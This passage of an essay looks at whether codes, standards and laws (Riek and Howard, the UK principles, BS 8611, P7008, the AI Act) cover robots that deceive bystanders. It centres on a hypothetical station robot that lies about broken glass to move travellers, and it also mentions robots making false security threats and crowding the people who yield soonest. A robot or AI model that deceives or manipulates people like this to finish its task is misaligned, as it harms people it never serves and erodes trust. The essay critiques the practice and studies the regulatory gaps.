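Of the documents covered here, *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* gives bystanders the fullest protection but has the least authority. In it, Riek and Howard proposed that a robot should, as far as feasible, behave "at least as respectful of human personhood as human actors" towards anyone it meets. It would be wrong for a station cleaner to lie about broken glass to get past a traveller, so it would be wrong for a robot too. Riek and Howard also want robots to be predictable, which counts against the cars and drones that keep their influence by being hard to predict.

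Other parts of the code were written with users in mind. Users should get indicators of what the robot is doing and an obvious way to switch it off, but an off switch doesn't much help a traveller who has no right to stop the station's robot. Riek and Howard also want informed consent wherever possible. They recognise that customers can't realistically give it to every sales robot they meet, and conclude that the people who design and sell the robots bear more of the responsibility for managing risk. This reasoning applies more strongly to bystanders, who aren't customers.

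The UK principles came out of a 2010 meeting organised by two research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. One principle is that designers shouldn't make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it plain that the robots are machines. This doesn't rule out the lie about glass, because the traveller is neither a user nor especially vulnerable and knows that the robot is a machine. Another principle, more useful to strangers, is that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

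BS 8611 advises designers to look for *ethical hazards* the way engineers look for sharp edges. These hazards are ways a robot could harm people's psychological or social wellbeing, including by deceiving them, and designers then try to reduce the risk. The method suits task-driven robots because a designer can apply it to a whole fleet before anyone encounters one. But the guide lets the designer decide how much a small deception matters, and a company under pressure to make its robots clean faster may give it little weight.

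P7008, a project of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sounds the most relevant because it is about nudging by robots. It defines nudges as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations that influence the behaviour or emotions of "a user". A standard with that definition would apply to a robot that nags its owner to exercise, but wouldn't clearly apply to one that frightens a passer-by.

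### Ten seconds at a time

If the robot tells its lie to 200 travellers a day and each loses ten seconds, together they lose about 33 minutes a day, or roughly 200 hours a year. Fifty such robots would take about 10,000 hours a year from people who had no reason to move. But each lie delays a traveller by only ten seconds, so the AI Act's requirement of significant harm will probably never be met. The American pavement laws don't apply inside the station, machinery law covers safety and stress, and companies don't have to follow the professional codes. Consumer law probably doesn't help either, because it protects people's decisions as consumers, and the traveller isn't buying anything from the robot.

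The same gap leaves room for robots to plead for pity when they have nothing to lose, give orders that sound as if security will enforce them, and routinely crowd the people who give way soonest. Each tactic is brief and does little harm to any one person, but the robot repeats it with thousands of people because it works.

A robot that lies 200 times a day to get through crowds is carrying out a company's policy, so a regulator could deal with the policy once instead of investigating each lie. A person who tells the same lie is deciding on the spot, and few people would want a regulator to investigate every such case. The law already prohibits littering because of what happens when everyone does it, even though one dropped wrapper does little harm. There is still a case for leaving the gap alone, because a rule strict enough to catch small lies might also discourage robots from speaking,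 as the rules Fiedler describes do.

Such a rule would be harder to enforce than to write. Travellers who believed the robot don't know they have anything to complain about, and those who noticed the deception are unlikely to report losing ten seconds. The company owns the record of which sentences the robot used and how quickly people moved after each one.
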